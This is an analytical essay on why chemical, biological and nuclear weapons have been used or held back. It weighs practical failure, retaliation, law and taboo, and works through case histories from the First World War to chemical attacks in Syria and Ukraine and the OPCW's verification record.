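# Why Some Technologies Are Absent: Practical Failure, Law and Taboo in Chemical, Biological and Nuclear Weapons, and What Follows for AI

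## Three weapons, and what it would mean to explain their absence

Diplomats group chemical, biological and nuclear weapons together as weapons of mass destruction. All three have been used in war less than well-informed people once expected. *The Nuclear Taboo*, by the political scientist Tannenwald, quotes the novelist C. P. Snow, who in 1960 called it a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. Richard Price, a historian of the prohibition on gas, says in BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a broadcast on American history, that everybody expected the Second World War to be a chemical war. Scholars still disagree about why these expectations were wrong. The answer now also matters to people who ask whether anyone could hold back artificial intelligence (AI) and who cite these weapons as precedents.

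### The weapons and their treaties

A chemical weapon kills or injures with a toxic substance, rather than with blast and fragments as an ordinary shell does. In 1899 the states at the Hague peace conference agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas (declaration quoted in NDU Press, 2020). Germany used canisters for its early gas attacks in the First World War, which the declaration did not cover. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of past attempts to restrict weapons, calls this a loophole. BackStory cites some estimates that 40% of artillery shells carried chemicals by the end of that war. The Geneva Protocol (1925) forbids states to use chemical or biological weapons in war, but not to make or store them. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 also forbids developing, producing and possessing chemical weapons,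 and provides for inspections. Oddly, it allows police to use riot control agents (irritants such as tear gas) on a crowd but forbids an army to use them on enemy soldiers.

A biological weapon spreads disease with a living agent, such as a bacterium or a virus, or poisons people with a toxin that an organism makes. Much of the material and equipment involved also has ordinary uses in medicine, farming and research. In *Concluding Observations*, a comparison of nuclear, biological and information technology, Harris counts more than 125 pathogens and toxins under the export controls that the Australia Group coordinates among its member governments. She adds that producing a weapons-grade agent and spreading it effectively is much harder than people generally believe. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 forbids states to develop, make or keep these weapons, but it has no inspectorate.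 A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council.

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since, although the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 at their peak in the 1980s. Nine states own them today: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. It bars every other member from having them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects those members. Harris explains that the five would not have accepted anything stricter.

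### Three kinds of absence

Calling a technology absent can mean that nobody develops it, that nobody possesses it, or that its owners do not use it. Arguments about these weapons often shift between these meanings, and the treaties address different ones. The Geneva Protocol covers use, the BWC and the CWC cover development and possession, and the NPT is meant to keep most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) dates the shift from rules about wartime use to rules about peacetime spread to the arrival of the atomic bomb.

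Nuclear weapons exist, but no state has used them in war since 1945, and most of the states that could build them do not have them. These two facts may well have different explanations, because a government that fears nuclear retaliation has a reason not to use a bomb and an equally good reason to own one. Tannenwald notes that Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons as simply the latest military equipment. Neither did, and a theory of why states have not used nuclear weapons will not explain why these two never acquired them.

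The absence of chemical weapons has changed in kind over time. During the Second World War, nearly every major power held a stockpile, typically many tens of thousands of tons, according to the military historian Bret Devereaux's blog essay *Collections* (ACOUP, 2020). Germany and the Western Allies had gas but did not use it on each other's armies. Most of the same states have since destroyed their stocks, so they could not start a gas war at short notice today even if they wanted to.

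No country openly has a biological weapons programme, which makes these weapons look like the most complete case of absence. But the Soviet Union signed the treaties and went on developing them, as Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, points out in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. When a state can pursue a technology in secret, its official absence doesn't show that nobody is developing it.

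### Did gas fail while the others were restrained?

According to a popular view, armies gave up gas because it works badly in conventional war, while law or shared norms hold back nuclear and biological weapons.

The case for the first half is strong. Devereaux argues that against a well-equipped, fast-moving army, gas does less than the same weight of high explosive. He also notes that the United States and Russia have stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which they still want, yet dismantled their capacity for chemical war. A general dislike of cruel weapons would not explain why they gave up gas but not the other two.

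That explanation does not fit nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth call them uniquely effective and say this is why nuclear disarmament has failed. Heninger counts about ten countries that own them, far fewer than the number that could. He also describes the treaties and taboos against biological weapons as among the strongest, and Harris thinks a highly lethal agent that passes from person to person could cause massive loss of life. So gas would be a practical failure, which armies dropped because something else worked better. Nuclear and biological weapons would be cases of restraint, in which an actor holds back from a technology that it wants, could have and would gain from.

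Devereaux would accept only half of this. He concludes that states ban a weapon only once it has become basically useless to the great powers, so in his view law does very little to restrain the use of any weapon.

The sorting matters because a ban on something useless is no evidence that useful things can be banned. If every successful ban covers a weapon that the strongest states did not much want, the record gives little reason to expect that a plainly useful technology like AI can be restricted. One clear case of would-be users giving up a weapon they wanted would change that conclusion, and it would then be worth knowing exactly why they did.

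The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas warns that people look back at an abandoned technology and assume that it was never viable, and that states would have raced for it if it had been. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Hindsight can make a hard choice look obvious, so the claim that a weapon was useless needs evidence just as much as the claim that a norm held.

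### A decision rule

The best concept for explaining these absences comes from Devereaux's own essay. A weapon's value over replacement, meaning what it adds beyond the best alternative available to the same actor, matters more than its usefulness in the abstract. This value depends on the actor as well as the weapon. Gas adds little for an air force with guided bombs but may add a good deal for a regime reduced to dropping barrels of explosive and scrap.

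Against that value stand three costs. An actor uses a weapon when

*V > R + L + S*

where *V* is value over replacement, *R* the expected cost of retaliation, *L* the expected legal penalty and *S* the expected cost of stigma. "Expected" has its usual meaning, the size of the cost multiplied by the chance of paying it.

If *V* is zero or negative, the actor would abstain even without law or stigma, so its abstention is no evidence of how strong either is. We can see their effect only where *V* is positive and the actor still abstains, and even then we must first subtract the expected losses from retaliation. Suppose a weapon would add 5 units of value to the actor, and the actor expects to lose 2 to retaliation. If it abstains, law and stigma must together count for at least 3. If it expects to lose 8, fear of retaliation is enough to explain its abstention, and the case is no evidence about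 law or stigma.

The same reasoning covers the decision to build a weapon, but the actor must also pay for the programme and discount the weapon's value by the chance that the programme fails. Technical difficulty affects the decision by raising both the cost and the chance of failure.

Taboos fit the rule less well. A taboo in the strict sense is a norm so strong that people refuse without weighing costs and benefits, so they never compare *V* with anything. From outside, this looks the same as a very large *S*, and we can tell the two apart only from a record of how officials deliberated.

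The war in the Pacific shows how much the explanation depends on *V*. American troops faced Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), Price and Tannenwald judged that gas would have been enormously effective there and that the United States faced no threat of retaliation. The United States still used none. If they are right on both counts, *V* was positive, *R* was close to zero, and law and stigma are the leading candidates to explain the restraint. Devereaux doubts that any power in that war would have refrained from using gas if it had thought gas would win the war. That may be true, but the test is too strict, because a weapon can beat the alternatives on one island without winning a war. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas in 1945. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) takes the proposal as evidence that a taboo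 can lose its hold on individuals when it conflicts with another norm. At the very least, a senior commander was willing to consider gas, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo in the strict sense.

### What each explanation leads one to expect

All five of the usual explanations account for the bare fact that a weapon is missing. They differ over where it should turn up.

| Explanation | What one should see if it is right | What would count against it |
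|---|---|---|
| Practical failure | Actors use the weapon wherever their alternatives are worse | An actor with nothing better to hand still abstains |
| Fear of retaliation | Actors use it against those who cannot answer | An actor abstains although its enemy cannot answer |
| Technical difficulty | Actors try to build it and fail | Capable states never try |
| Law | Behaviour changes when a state joins a treaty, and states cheat where nobody inspects | Behaviour is the same before and after joining |
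| Taboo | Actors refuse even where use is safe and useful, and anyone who breaks the taboo hides it | Officials weigh the weapon like any other, or use it openly |

To use Maas's count of nuclear programmes as evidence of technical difficulty, we would need to know why each government stopped, since a government can abandon a programme that has not failed. A secret programme that violates a treaty shows that the treaty did not prevent development, which counts against law as the explanation. But the secrecy also suggests that the government expected to face consequences if it was caught, and its spending suggests that it valued the weapon. Cheating is therefore some of the best evidence that a banned weapon was not merely useless, though governments do sometimes spend money on useless things.

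### Why the causes are hard to separate

Several explanations often fit the same cases. A speaker in Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018) observed that after 1918, the weaker a people was, the more likely a state was to use chemical weapons against it. Fear of retaliation explains this, because the weak cannot answer in kind. Practical failure also explains it, because gas works better on poor armies and civilians, who lack masks. Even stigma could explain it, if attackers expect less outcry over victims with few powerful friends.

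The nuclear record has a similar problem. Great powers have not used nuclear weapons on each other since 1945, but they have not fought large conventional wars with each other either. Tannenwald concedes that a general loss of interest in major war may explain why they have not used the weapons. She therefore looks at smaller, more lopsided wars in which a nuclear power fought an enemy without nuclear weapons, since deterrence explains least there.

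A harder problem is that one cause can work through another. Historians of the Second World War mostly give three reasons why the two sides in Europe did not gas each other: mutual threats of reprisal, public and official abhorrence backed by the Geneva Protocol, and armies that were not ready to fight with gas. The third reason was partly a result of the second, though it sounds purely practical. Price describes in the BackStory broadcast how requests for money failed because President Roosevelt believed the country was not supposed to use such weapons. The ban had therefore made gas less worth using before anyone considered whether to use it. In the terms of the decision rule, *S* had reduced *V* years earlier, and someone who measured only *V* in 1942 would have attributed the whole result to practical failure.

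Law and norms can likewise produce each other. Scharre and Lamberth trace the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons to ancient prohibitions on poison, so the norm came first. In Roosevelt's case, the law influenced the norm. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, so the treaty did not bind his government, but it had still set gas apart from other munitions. With civilian technologies, influence can run from norms to rules and back. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how a public backlash against early trials that deliberately infected volunteers led to strict ethics rules, and how opinion then turned against all such trials.

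The threat of retaliation is also hard to separate from law and taboo. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all declared that the Geneva Protocol would no longer bind them if another state broke it, which turned a legal ban into something close to a formal promise to answer in kind. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo both reinforces deterrence and restrains leaders where deterrence does not operate.

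Price and Tannenwald conclude that dividing the causes into norms and everything else may be a false dichotomy, since armies would not have looked for alternatives to gas if they had seen it as just another kind of shell. This seems right as a warning against assigning percentages, since nobody is going to show that stigma accounts for 30% of the outcome. But we can still compare cases, because the causes are not always all present. Some enemies cannot retaliate in kind, some armies have no better weapon, some treaties have no inspectors, and some states join treaties late. If a weapon stays out of use where one of the supposed causes is missing, that cause was not necessary in that case.

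## Why poison gas does little against a prepared army

The first reason to consider gas a practical failure is that soldiers can protect themselves against it. The Harvard biochemist Meselson (1990) pointed out in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* that a well-fitted mask completely protects the eyes and lungs. Adding an overgarment, gloves and overboots gives a soldier essentially complete protection against every known chemical agent, while nothing a soldier can wear protects as well against bullets, blast or fire.

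Meselson judged that chemical shells could often match or beat the same weight of high explosive against unprotected soldiers, and could do much better against men in foxholes. Against soldiers with masks and suits, high explosive does better. This would explain why nearly every modern army issues masks while only a few ever acquired gas. He also counted roughly 200 wars between 1918 and 1990. Only a few involved gas, and in each of those the victims had no masks at first. The lack of masks may not fully explain why they were attacked with gas, because forces without masks mostly could not retaliate either.

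Devereaux's ACOUP essay puts prices on the argument. In 2020 a modern American mask with filters cost about $270 and a protective suit somewhat less, and he allows $500 to $600 a soldier for the whole outfit. A rifle cost about $700. For a division of 15,000 the bill is

15,000 × $500 = $7.5 million, or 15,000 × $600 = $9 million.

*The Military Logic Behind Assad's Use of Chemical Weapons* (O'Brien and Stein, 2018) quotes a 1980s CIA estimate that Iraq had spent slightly over $200 million in capital on its chemical programme during the previous decade. The same sum would buy one protective outfit each for about 330,000 to 400,000 soldiers, or 22 to 27 divisions. Adjusted for inflation, it would buy even more, because Iraq's spending is in older dollars than the price of the outfits.

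Each soldier needs more than one outfit, however. A reader of Devereaux's essay objected that a soldier in a contaminated area must replace the kit every 3 to 24 hours, depending on the agent. If a whole division changed once a day at $500 per soldier, it would spend $200 million in 27 days. If it changed every three hours, it would spend that much in less than four days. But an attacker could only impose those costs by keeping the entire division under gas, and an attacker with that much artillery or air power could use it to deliver explosives instead. The comparison between gas and explosives determines *V*, the weapon's value over replacement. The price of suits matters mainly because any well-funded army can afford them.

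### What gas did in the First World War

Gas was used on its largest scale between 1915 and 1918, and casualty figures vary a good deal. Meselson attributes about 3% of the 15 million casualties on the Western Front to gas, and says 2–3% of American and British mustard gas casualties died. An essay from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, gives the same death rate for everyone gassed on that front. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018) gives much higher totals, but they cover the whole war.

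| Source | Gas casualties | Gas deaths | Share of gas casualties who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meselson | About 450,000, Western Front (3% of 15 million) | No total | 2–3%, American and British mustard casualties |
| Cato Institute | No total | Considerably under 1% of battle deaths | 2–3%, Western Front |
| Carnegie Council | 1 million, whole war | 90,000, whole war | 9% (90,000 of 1 million) |

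Most of the difference in casualties comes from Russia. Carnegie Council counts 425,000 Russian gas casualties, which brings the total to 875,000 when added to Meselson's 450,000. It attributes the Russian number largely to a lack of protective gear. The death rates also suggest that protection mattered. If 2–3% of the Western Front's 450,000 casualties died, that is 9,000 to 13,500 deaths. The other 76,000 or more would have occurred among about 550,000 casualties elsewhere, a death rate of about 14%. A man gassed on another front was therefore five or six times as likely to die, which is roughly what we would expect if Meselson's argument about masks is right. However, this calculation mixes estimates from different authors, so it is not very reliable.

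Traditional weapons killed a larger share of the people they hit than gas did. According to the Cato Institute, a wound from a traditional weapon was 10 to 12 times as likely to be fatal as gassing. That ratio depends on the low death rate among gas casualties on the Western Front. With the Carnegie Council's death rate of 9%, the ratio falls to between two and four.

Some of the raw casualty counts are also suspect. The Cato Institute cites an estimate that the British quintupled their figures from the first German gas attack for effect. American records show unusually high gas casualties, but Meselson cites a 1926 study in which the Army's own medical department attributed most of them to malingering.

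Injuries count as well as deaths, since a soldier with mustard burns may be out of action for weeks. Devereaux claims the war's artillery casualties clearly show that a ton of high explosive was more effective than a ton of mustard gas. But Meselson concludes from records of German ammunition orders and British casualties in 1917 and 1918 that a chemical shell caused about as many casualties as an explosive one. This supports only Devereaux's more modest claim, that gas was no better than the shells armies already had.

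Poison gas fell far short of what its promoters had promised. NDU Press quotes the developer of a British gas weapon, who calculated that mass production would cut the cost of killing Germans to sixteen shillings each. According to the Cato Institute, killing one person took more than a ton of gas on average.

The best evidence of failure comes from mustard gas, the most effective chemical weapon of the war. Germany introduced it in the summer of 1917 and was the only side to have it for over a year, until the last weeks of the war. Allied troops had masks but little effective protection for their skin. Yet Meselson finds no evident effect on the course of the fighting, and the official British history concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". Meselson cites a 1959 Johns Hopkins University study for the US Army, which found that armies used gas mainly on troops in fixed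 positions. When soldiers left their trenches to attack, defenders stopped them with machine guns and artillery.

### How modern armies fight

Devereaux takes his second argument, about movement, from the political scientist Stephen Biddle, whose book *Military Power* (2004) describes what Biddle calls the modern system. By 1918 artillery could destroy almost any position its crews could see, and frontal attacks were hopeless. Armies adapted by spreading out, hiding, and moving from one covered position to the next. An attacker would use fire to pin down part of the enemy force and then go around it. Small units needed to act faster than headquarters could send orders, so commanders had to let junior officers and sergeants make decisions.

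These methods, along with tanks, broke the trench stalemate that gas had failed to break. They are hard to copy because an army needs vehicles and radios for nearly everyone, years of training, and a government that trusts its junior officers. Dictators who fear a coup usually don't trust theirs. Armies that cannot fight this way fall back on trenches and sieges, which Devereaux calls the static system. Iraq did so in the 1991 war over Kuwait, despite having plenty of modern equipment. Devereaux puts the number killed at 292 for the American-led coalition and more than 25,000 for Iraq.

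Gas is poorly suited to fast-moving warfare. If the agent lingers, it contaminates ground that the attacker's own troops need to cross. Agents that disperse quickly avoid this problem, but they are expensive and store badly, and most modern armoured vehicles protect their crews from them when closed up. Gas would still work against a static army, but a modern army can already defeat a static enemy with guided bombs and manoeuvre, so it has little reason to want gas. Devereaux gives the example of the second battle of Fallujah, in Iraq, where American, Iraqi and British forces took the city from insurgents in less than two months without using gas.

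For a modern army, *V* would be around zero or negative against either kind of enemy. It would be positive mainly when two static armies fight each other or when an army tries to terrorise civilians. Devereaux says these cases cover the great majority of chemical attacks.

This reasoning holds only if the two kinds of army are fairly distinct, and readers of the essay have questioned whether they are. One suggested that a poorer army could adopt the cheaper parts of the modern system, such as deep and well-hidden defences. Devereaux replied in the ACOUP comments that the parts do not work separately, because they all depend on quick communication and delegated command. He pointed to Saudi Arabia, which bought advanced aircraft but fell back on fairly indiscriminate bombing in Yemen. The reader answered that Germany had held the Western Front before 1918 with much the same defensive methods.

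The disagreement matters because an army halfway between the two systems might still find gas worth using.

 

The war in Ukraine is a test of whether gas does little against a prepared army. A reply beneath the essay argues that two modern armies can reach a stalemate without becoming static armies, and that gas does little to change the stalemate. But Small Wars Journal's *Gas from Above* (2026) argues that trench fighting and small drones have together brought chemical attacks back. According to the United States, Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 such attacks since 2023.

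### The weapons that great powers kept

Devereaux's comparison with landmines and cluster munitions depends on which states joined the treaties banning them. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans bombs and shells that scatter small bomblets, some of which lie unexploded for years and then kill civilians. Devereaux lists the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and both Koreas among the states outside the Ottawa Treaty. Most of the largest militaries have also stayed out of the cluster munitions ban.

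The United States had destroyed about 90% of its chemical weapons when Devereaux wrote in 2020, and it eliminated the rest by 2023, according to Wikipedia's *History of chemical warfare*. Russia says it has destroyed its stock too. Devereaux doubts that every state has been honest about this, and notes that Russia still uses chemical agents in espionage, but he thinks any hidden stocks are too small to use on a battlefield. He infers that these governments kept the weapons they expected to need, and that chemical weapons were not among them.

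Many states, including most of Europe, did join the landmine and cluster munitions bans. Devereaux responds that some of them do not expect to fight a conventional war, and that others have an American security guarantee and can rely on American cluster munitions if war comes.

Events since he wrote have largely supported his view. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the Ottawa Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025. When war seemed more likely, these countries dropped bans on weapons they thought would help them, but none left the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most other members of the Ottawa Treaty stayed in, however, including Britain, France and Germany.

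Even with these withdrawals, the comparison cannot separate the effect of usefulness from that of stigma. Gas differs from landmines in usefulness, but it also carries a much older and probably stronger stigma. Governments would behave as they have if they found gas more shameful than landmines.

### Slowing the enemy down

Studies for the US Army in the 1960s concluded that gas caused fewer casualties than conventional weapons among well-protected troops. Supporters of chemical weapons then began to argue that gas would slow the enemy instead. Protective clothing makes it harder to see, speak and handle equipment, and it traps heat. Meselson reports that adding the full American outfit to ordinary battle dress has about the same effect as raising the temperature by 10 degrees Fahrenheit (nearly 6 degrees Celsius).

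How much protective gear would slow an army depends on the weather and on training. In field exercises, units doing long, strenuous work in hot weather performed much worse in the gear, and so did poorly trained units. Trained units in cool or temperate weather carried out their missions nearly as well as usual. A computer model built for the US Department of Defense in 1975 predicted much more severe effects, but its final report said that no troop test or field experiment supported them. The slowing effect is real, but it would be an unreliable basis for planning a campaign.

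Another reader proposed using gas on supply depots and airfields, where it would force everyone to work in masks. Devereaux replied that an army able to find and hit a depot would do better to destroy it with precision-guided explosives. Meselson had made a similar argument about Bigeye, an American chemical bomb that supporters wanted to use to slow repairs to enemy runways. Delivering it would have put valuable aircraft and crews at risk, while the defender could make up the lost time by adding repair workers.

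Devereaux's reply assumes that the attacker has enough precision weapons. He suggests that the Soviet Union may have kept its gas because it lacked them. Both superpowers held tens of thousands of tons of chemical agents during the Cold War, and Carnegie Council says that Soviet plans in the 1960s for invading Europe called for extensive use of nerve gas. These stockpiles and plans count against the claim that gas was plainly useless to strong armies. Devereaux reads the American programme as a long search for some use for a weapon the country already owned, and he notes that American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the Soviets would use theirs. Each side may also have wanted a stock to deter the other. Still, both took decades to reach the conclusion that he regards as obvious.

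### Civilians and insurgents

Civilians rarely have masks. Meselson warned that nerve gas in a populated area could kill far more civilians than soldiers if only the soldiers had protection. Britain gave out tens of millions of masks early in the Second World War, and Devereaux thinks rich countries could do so again. But O'Brien (2017) argues in *Echoes of the Past* that protecting a whole population costs too much for even the most advanced economies. At Devereaux's price of $270 each, masks for 60 million people would cost about $16 billion. Only a rich country could afford that, even spread over several years, and suits and training would add a great deal to the cost.

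Insurgents often have little protection against these weapons. In *Long Ignored*, Cross (2017) accepts that chemical and biological weapons offer little against a well-equipped army, but argues that they work against guerrillas. His main example is Rhodesia, whose white-minority government used both in the 1970s. If the Rhodesian sources are credible, these weapons at times caused more guerrilla casualties than conventional operations did. O'Brien and Stein make a similar argument about Syria, where the army was short of precision weapons.

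Mauroni (2015), in *Not Crossing a Red Line*, was more sceptical, judging that chlorine attacks had not significantly helped the Syrian government, whose conventional forces did nearly all the killing and took nearly all the ground. But he was writing about improvised chlorine bombs, while O'Brien and Stein also had nerve agents in mind, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

This is consistent with Devereaux's view that gas is more useful to a weak army with poor alternatives. But it limits what "practical failure" can explain, because a government with different enemies may still want a weapon that failed against prepared armies.

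Devereaux's argument is less secure when modern armies fight insurgents. The United States used the riot control agent CS on a large scale in Vietnam. Meselson describes it as a force multiplier, which American troops combined with conventional weapons against an enemy without masks. Devereaux's essay leaves out non-lethal agents, which helps his case, because a rich and mobile army evidently found gas useful in Vietnam. According to O'Brien, during the war in Algeria the French officer David Galula suggested turning a forest where insurgents sheltered into a testing range for chemical weapons, and his commanders refused. The insurgents could not have retaliated with chemical weapons, so unless the commanders thought the idea would not work, law or stigma probably played some part in their decision.

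### Why ban a weapon that armies do not want?

Even if Devereaux is right that great powers ban only the weapons they have no use for, the ban may still matter.

Governments give up little by signing a treaty against a weapon that is not very useful, but this does not explain why they would want the treaty. One of his readers observed that no government would sign a treaty against using toy foam-dart guns in war, although no army has any use for them. Governments negotiated over gas because enough people objected to it. On this view, the low usefulness of gas and the moral objections to it both contributed, and it is a mistake to ask which was the real cause.

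A treaty can also outlast the conditions that made it easy to sign. Devereaux expects chemical warfare to return if someone develops an agent that defeats protective gear, but the treaty has helped to ensure that such a return would be slow. He points out that the great powers have been dismantling or converting their factories, so a government that suddenly wanted gas would have to restart production in the middle of a war.

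Suppose a new agent raised the value of gas in the decision rule to 5 units, while retaliation, legal penalties and stigma together subtracted 3. A government with a stockpile would use it. If the government first had to rebuild its factories and stocks, that would subtract another 4 units, and it would not use gas because the total of 7 would exceed the value. The treaty would then have prevented a chemical attack, even though states had signed it because they thought gas was nearly useless.

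## Where chemical weapons are still used, and what the ban does about it

By July 2023 the members of the CWC had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. Even so, investigators have confirmed toxic chemicals on the battlefields of Syria and Ukraine, and the United States accuses Sudan's army of using them too. If gas is a practical failure, it should turn up where armies are weak or their victims have no masks. If law and taboo restrain its use, we should expect users to hide their attacks, deny them and face consequences for them. A single attack can fit both predictions, so it helps to start with a war that predates the CWC.

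### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and within two years was defending its own territory. It used mustard gas from 1983 and the nerve agent tabun from 1984, mainly to break up massed attacks by Iranian infantry, many of them volunteers with little training and poor masks. Both armies fought mostly from fixed lines. Devereaux would expect gas to be worth using in this kind of war.

Gas helped Iraq in its war with Iran. By 1988 Iraqi troops were using nerve agents to support their own attacks, and that April they recaptured the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years, in less than two days. But Iraq also had far more men, tanks and guns there than the defenders, so it is hard to say how much gas contributed. A 1991 CIA report put Iran's casualties from gas at more than 50,000, in a war that killed several hundred thousand people.

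The Iraqi government also gassed its own Kurdish citizens. In March 1988 its aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town that Iranian troops and their Kurdish allies had just taken, and killed between 3,000 and 5,000 people, nearly all of them civilians. The army also used gas on Kurdish villagers, who had no protection, as part of a campaign to empty the countryside.

Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931, so its attacks on Iran were plainly illegal. Whether the Protocol covered a government's attacks on its own people was less clear. In 1984, United Nations experts confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun. Two years later, a Security Council resolution deplored the use of chemical weapons without naming the user. The Council's president then named Iraq in a statement, but the Council imposed no sanctions. The United States condemned the attacks in March 1984, restored diplomatic relations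 with Iraq that November, and kept giving it intelligence about Iranian forces. Western governments did restrict exports of some ingredients for chemical weapons, and the Australia Group grew out of that effort.

Iraq denied the attacks until July 1988, when its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted them and claimed that Iran had used gas first. By then Iraq had almost no reason to fear a penalty, so *L* in the decision rule was close to zero. Iraq's *V* was positive, and it acted as the rule predicts.

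### What the CWC added

The CWC took effect in 1997. Its members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to run it, and 193 states now belong. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors check the declaration on site and then watch the state destroy what it declared. Members have declared 72,304 tonnes in all, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student briefing from the World Federation of United Nations Associations. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) records that the destruction ended in July 2023.

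Under the treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to harm people with it, even if it isn't on the treaty's lists. Chlorine, which waterworks use legally, becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. Inspectors therefore also visit civilian chemical plants, and the 2027 budget pays for 241 of these visits. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand an inspection at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

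The OPCW has much less power to find out who used a chemical weapon than to find out whether one was used. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) explains how this came about. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The Council's members could not agree to renew it in 2017, so the following year the OPCW's own members told its staff to take over, but only for Syria. Fernando Arias, the director-general at the time of the statement, said that a power to name culprits in any country had been "out of the question". In other countries, OPCW staff could help a member with its own investigation if the member asked.

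### Syria after it joined

Syria stayed outside the treaty until 2013. That August, sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined in September to avoid them (WTOP News, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and other countries helped to remove and destroy them.

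The Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war up to early 2019. It attributed about 98% of them to the government and found that about 90% came after Ghouta. Most of the attacks involved chlorine, which Syria could lawfully own, but the government used sarin again in 2017.

By January 2026, the OPCW's investigators had named those responsible for seven attacks. Their latest finding, reported in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), is that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. People sheltering underground are hard to hit with ordinary bombs, and those in the caves had little protection against gas, which fits O'Brien and Stein's account of an army short of precision weapons. The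 investigators also found that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas, so the government was not the only weak force in the war that wanted chemical weapons.

Syria's declaration was false as well. Inspectors have raised 26 problems with it since 2014 and had resolved only seven by March 2026. They suspect that more than 100 undeclared sites played some part in the programme. President Assad fell in December 2024, and his successors let inspectors in. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's new government counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026).

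In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, its first such operation there since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that all 42 were unfilled. By December 2013, inspectors had seen only the unfilled munitions that Syria chose to declare, although Dawn reported that month that they had verified the destruction of all the country's unfilled munitions.

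Checking is difficult even with a friendly government. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious cylinders. Syrian officials told them the cylinders had left the base a month earlier and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

The 2013 agreement still removed 1,300 tonnes of agents that the government could otherwise have used. But the government continued to want to use chemical weapons, and it kept illegal bombs for over a decade, which is good evidence that it valued them.

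### Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russia of routinely using gas in trench fighting. It had recorded more than 12,500 incidents by March 2026, according to the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW's *Statement by the delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session*. By the end of November the total since February 2023 was 14,189, and 3,664 soldiers had sought medical help, according to UA.NEWS's *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy*. That is an average of about ten incidents a day, with about one soldier seeking help for every four incidents.

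These figures come from one side in the war, and Ukraine cannot identify the chemical in most cases. A Ukrainian colonel told the Kyiv Independent that his service had identified the gas in only 15 of 323 incidents in one month of 2024 (*UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*). The totals also suggest that the attacks have become less frequent, though Ukraine may be recording fewer of them. Ukraine had counted about 4,600 by the end of October 2024, and the later totals imply roughly 480 a month from then to March 2026 and about 200 a month after that.

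The OPCW has confirmed much less than this. OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found the riot control agent CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. OPCW staff made two more technical visits, and laboratories found CS both times. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* overstated the first result, because the OPCW had not said who used the grenade. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes a note from the OPCW staff saying that their task "was never to look at where the grenades came from".

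Ukraine tried to fill that gap with a national investigation of a single attack on 20 September 2024, and published the results on 17 November 2026. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping a tear gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. They also traced the type of grenade from a Russian state arms factory, through a military arsenal, to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. The OPCW gave technical help and confirmed that Ukraine's methods for handling the evidence met its standards, but it has still not attributed any attack in Ukraine to Russia.

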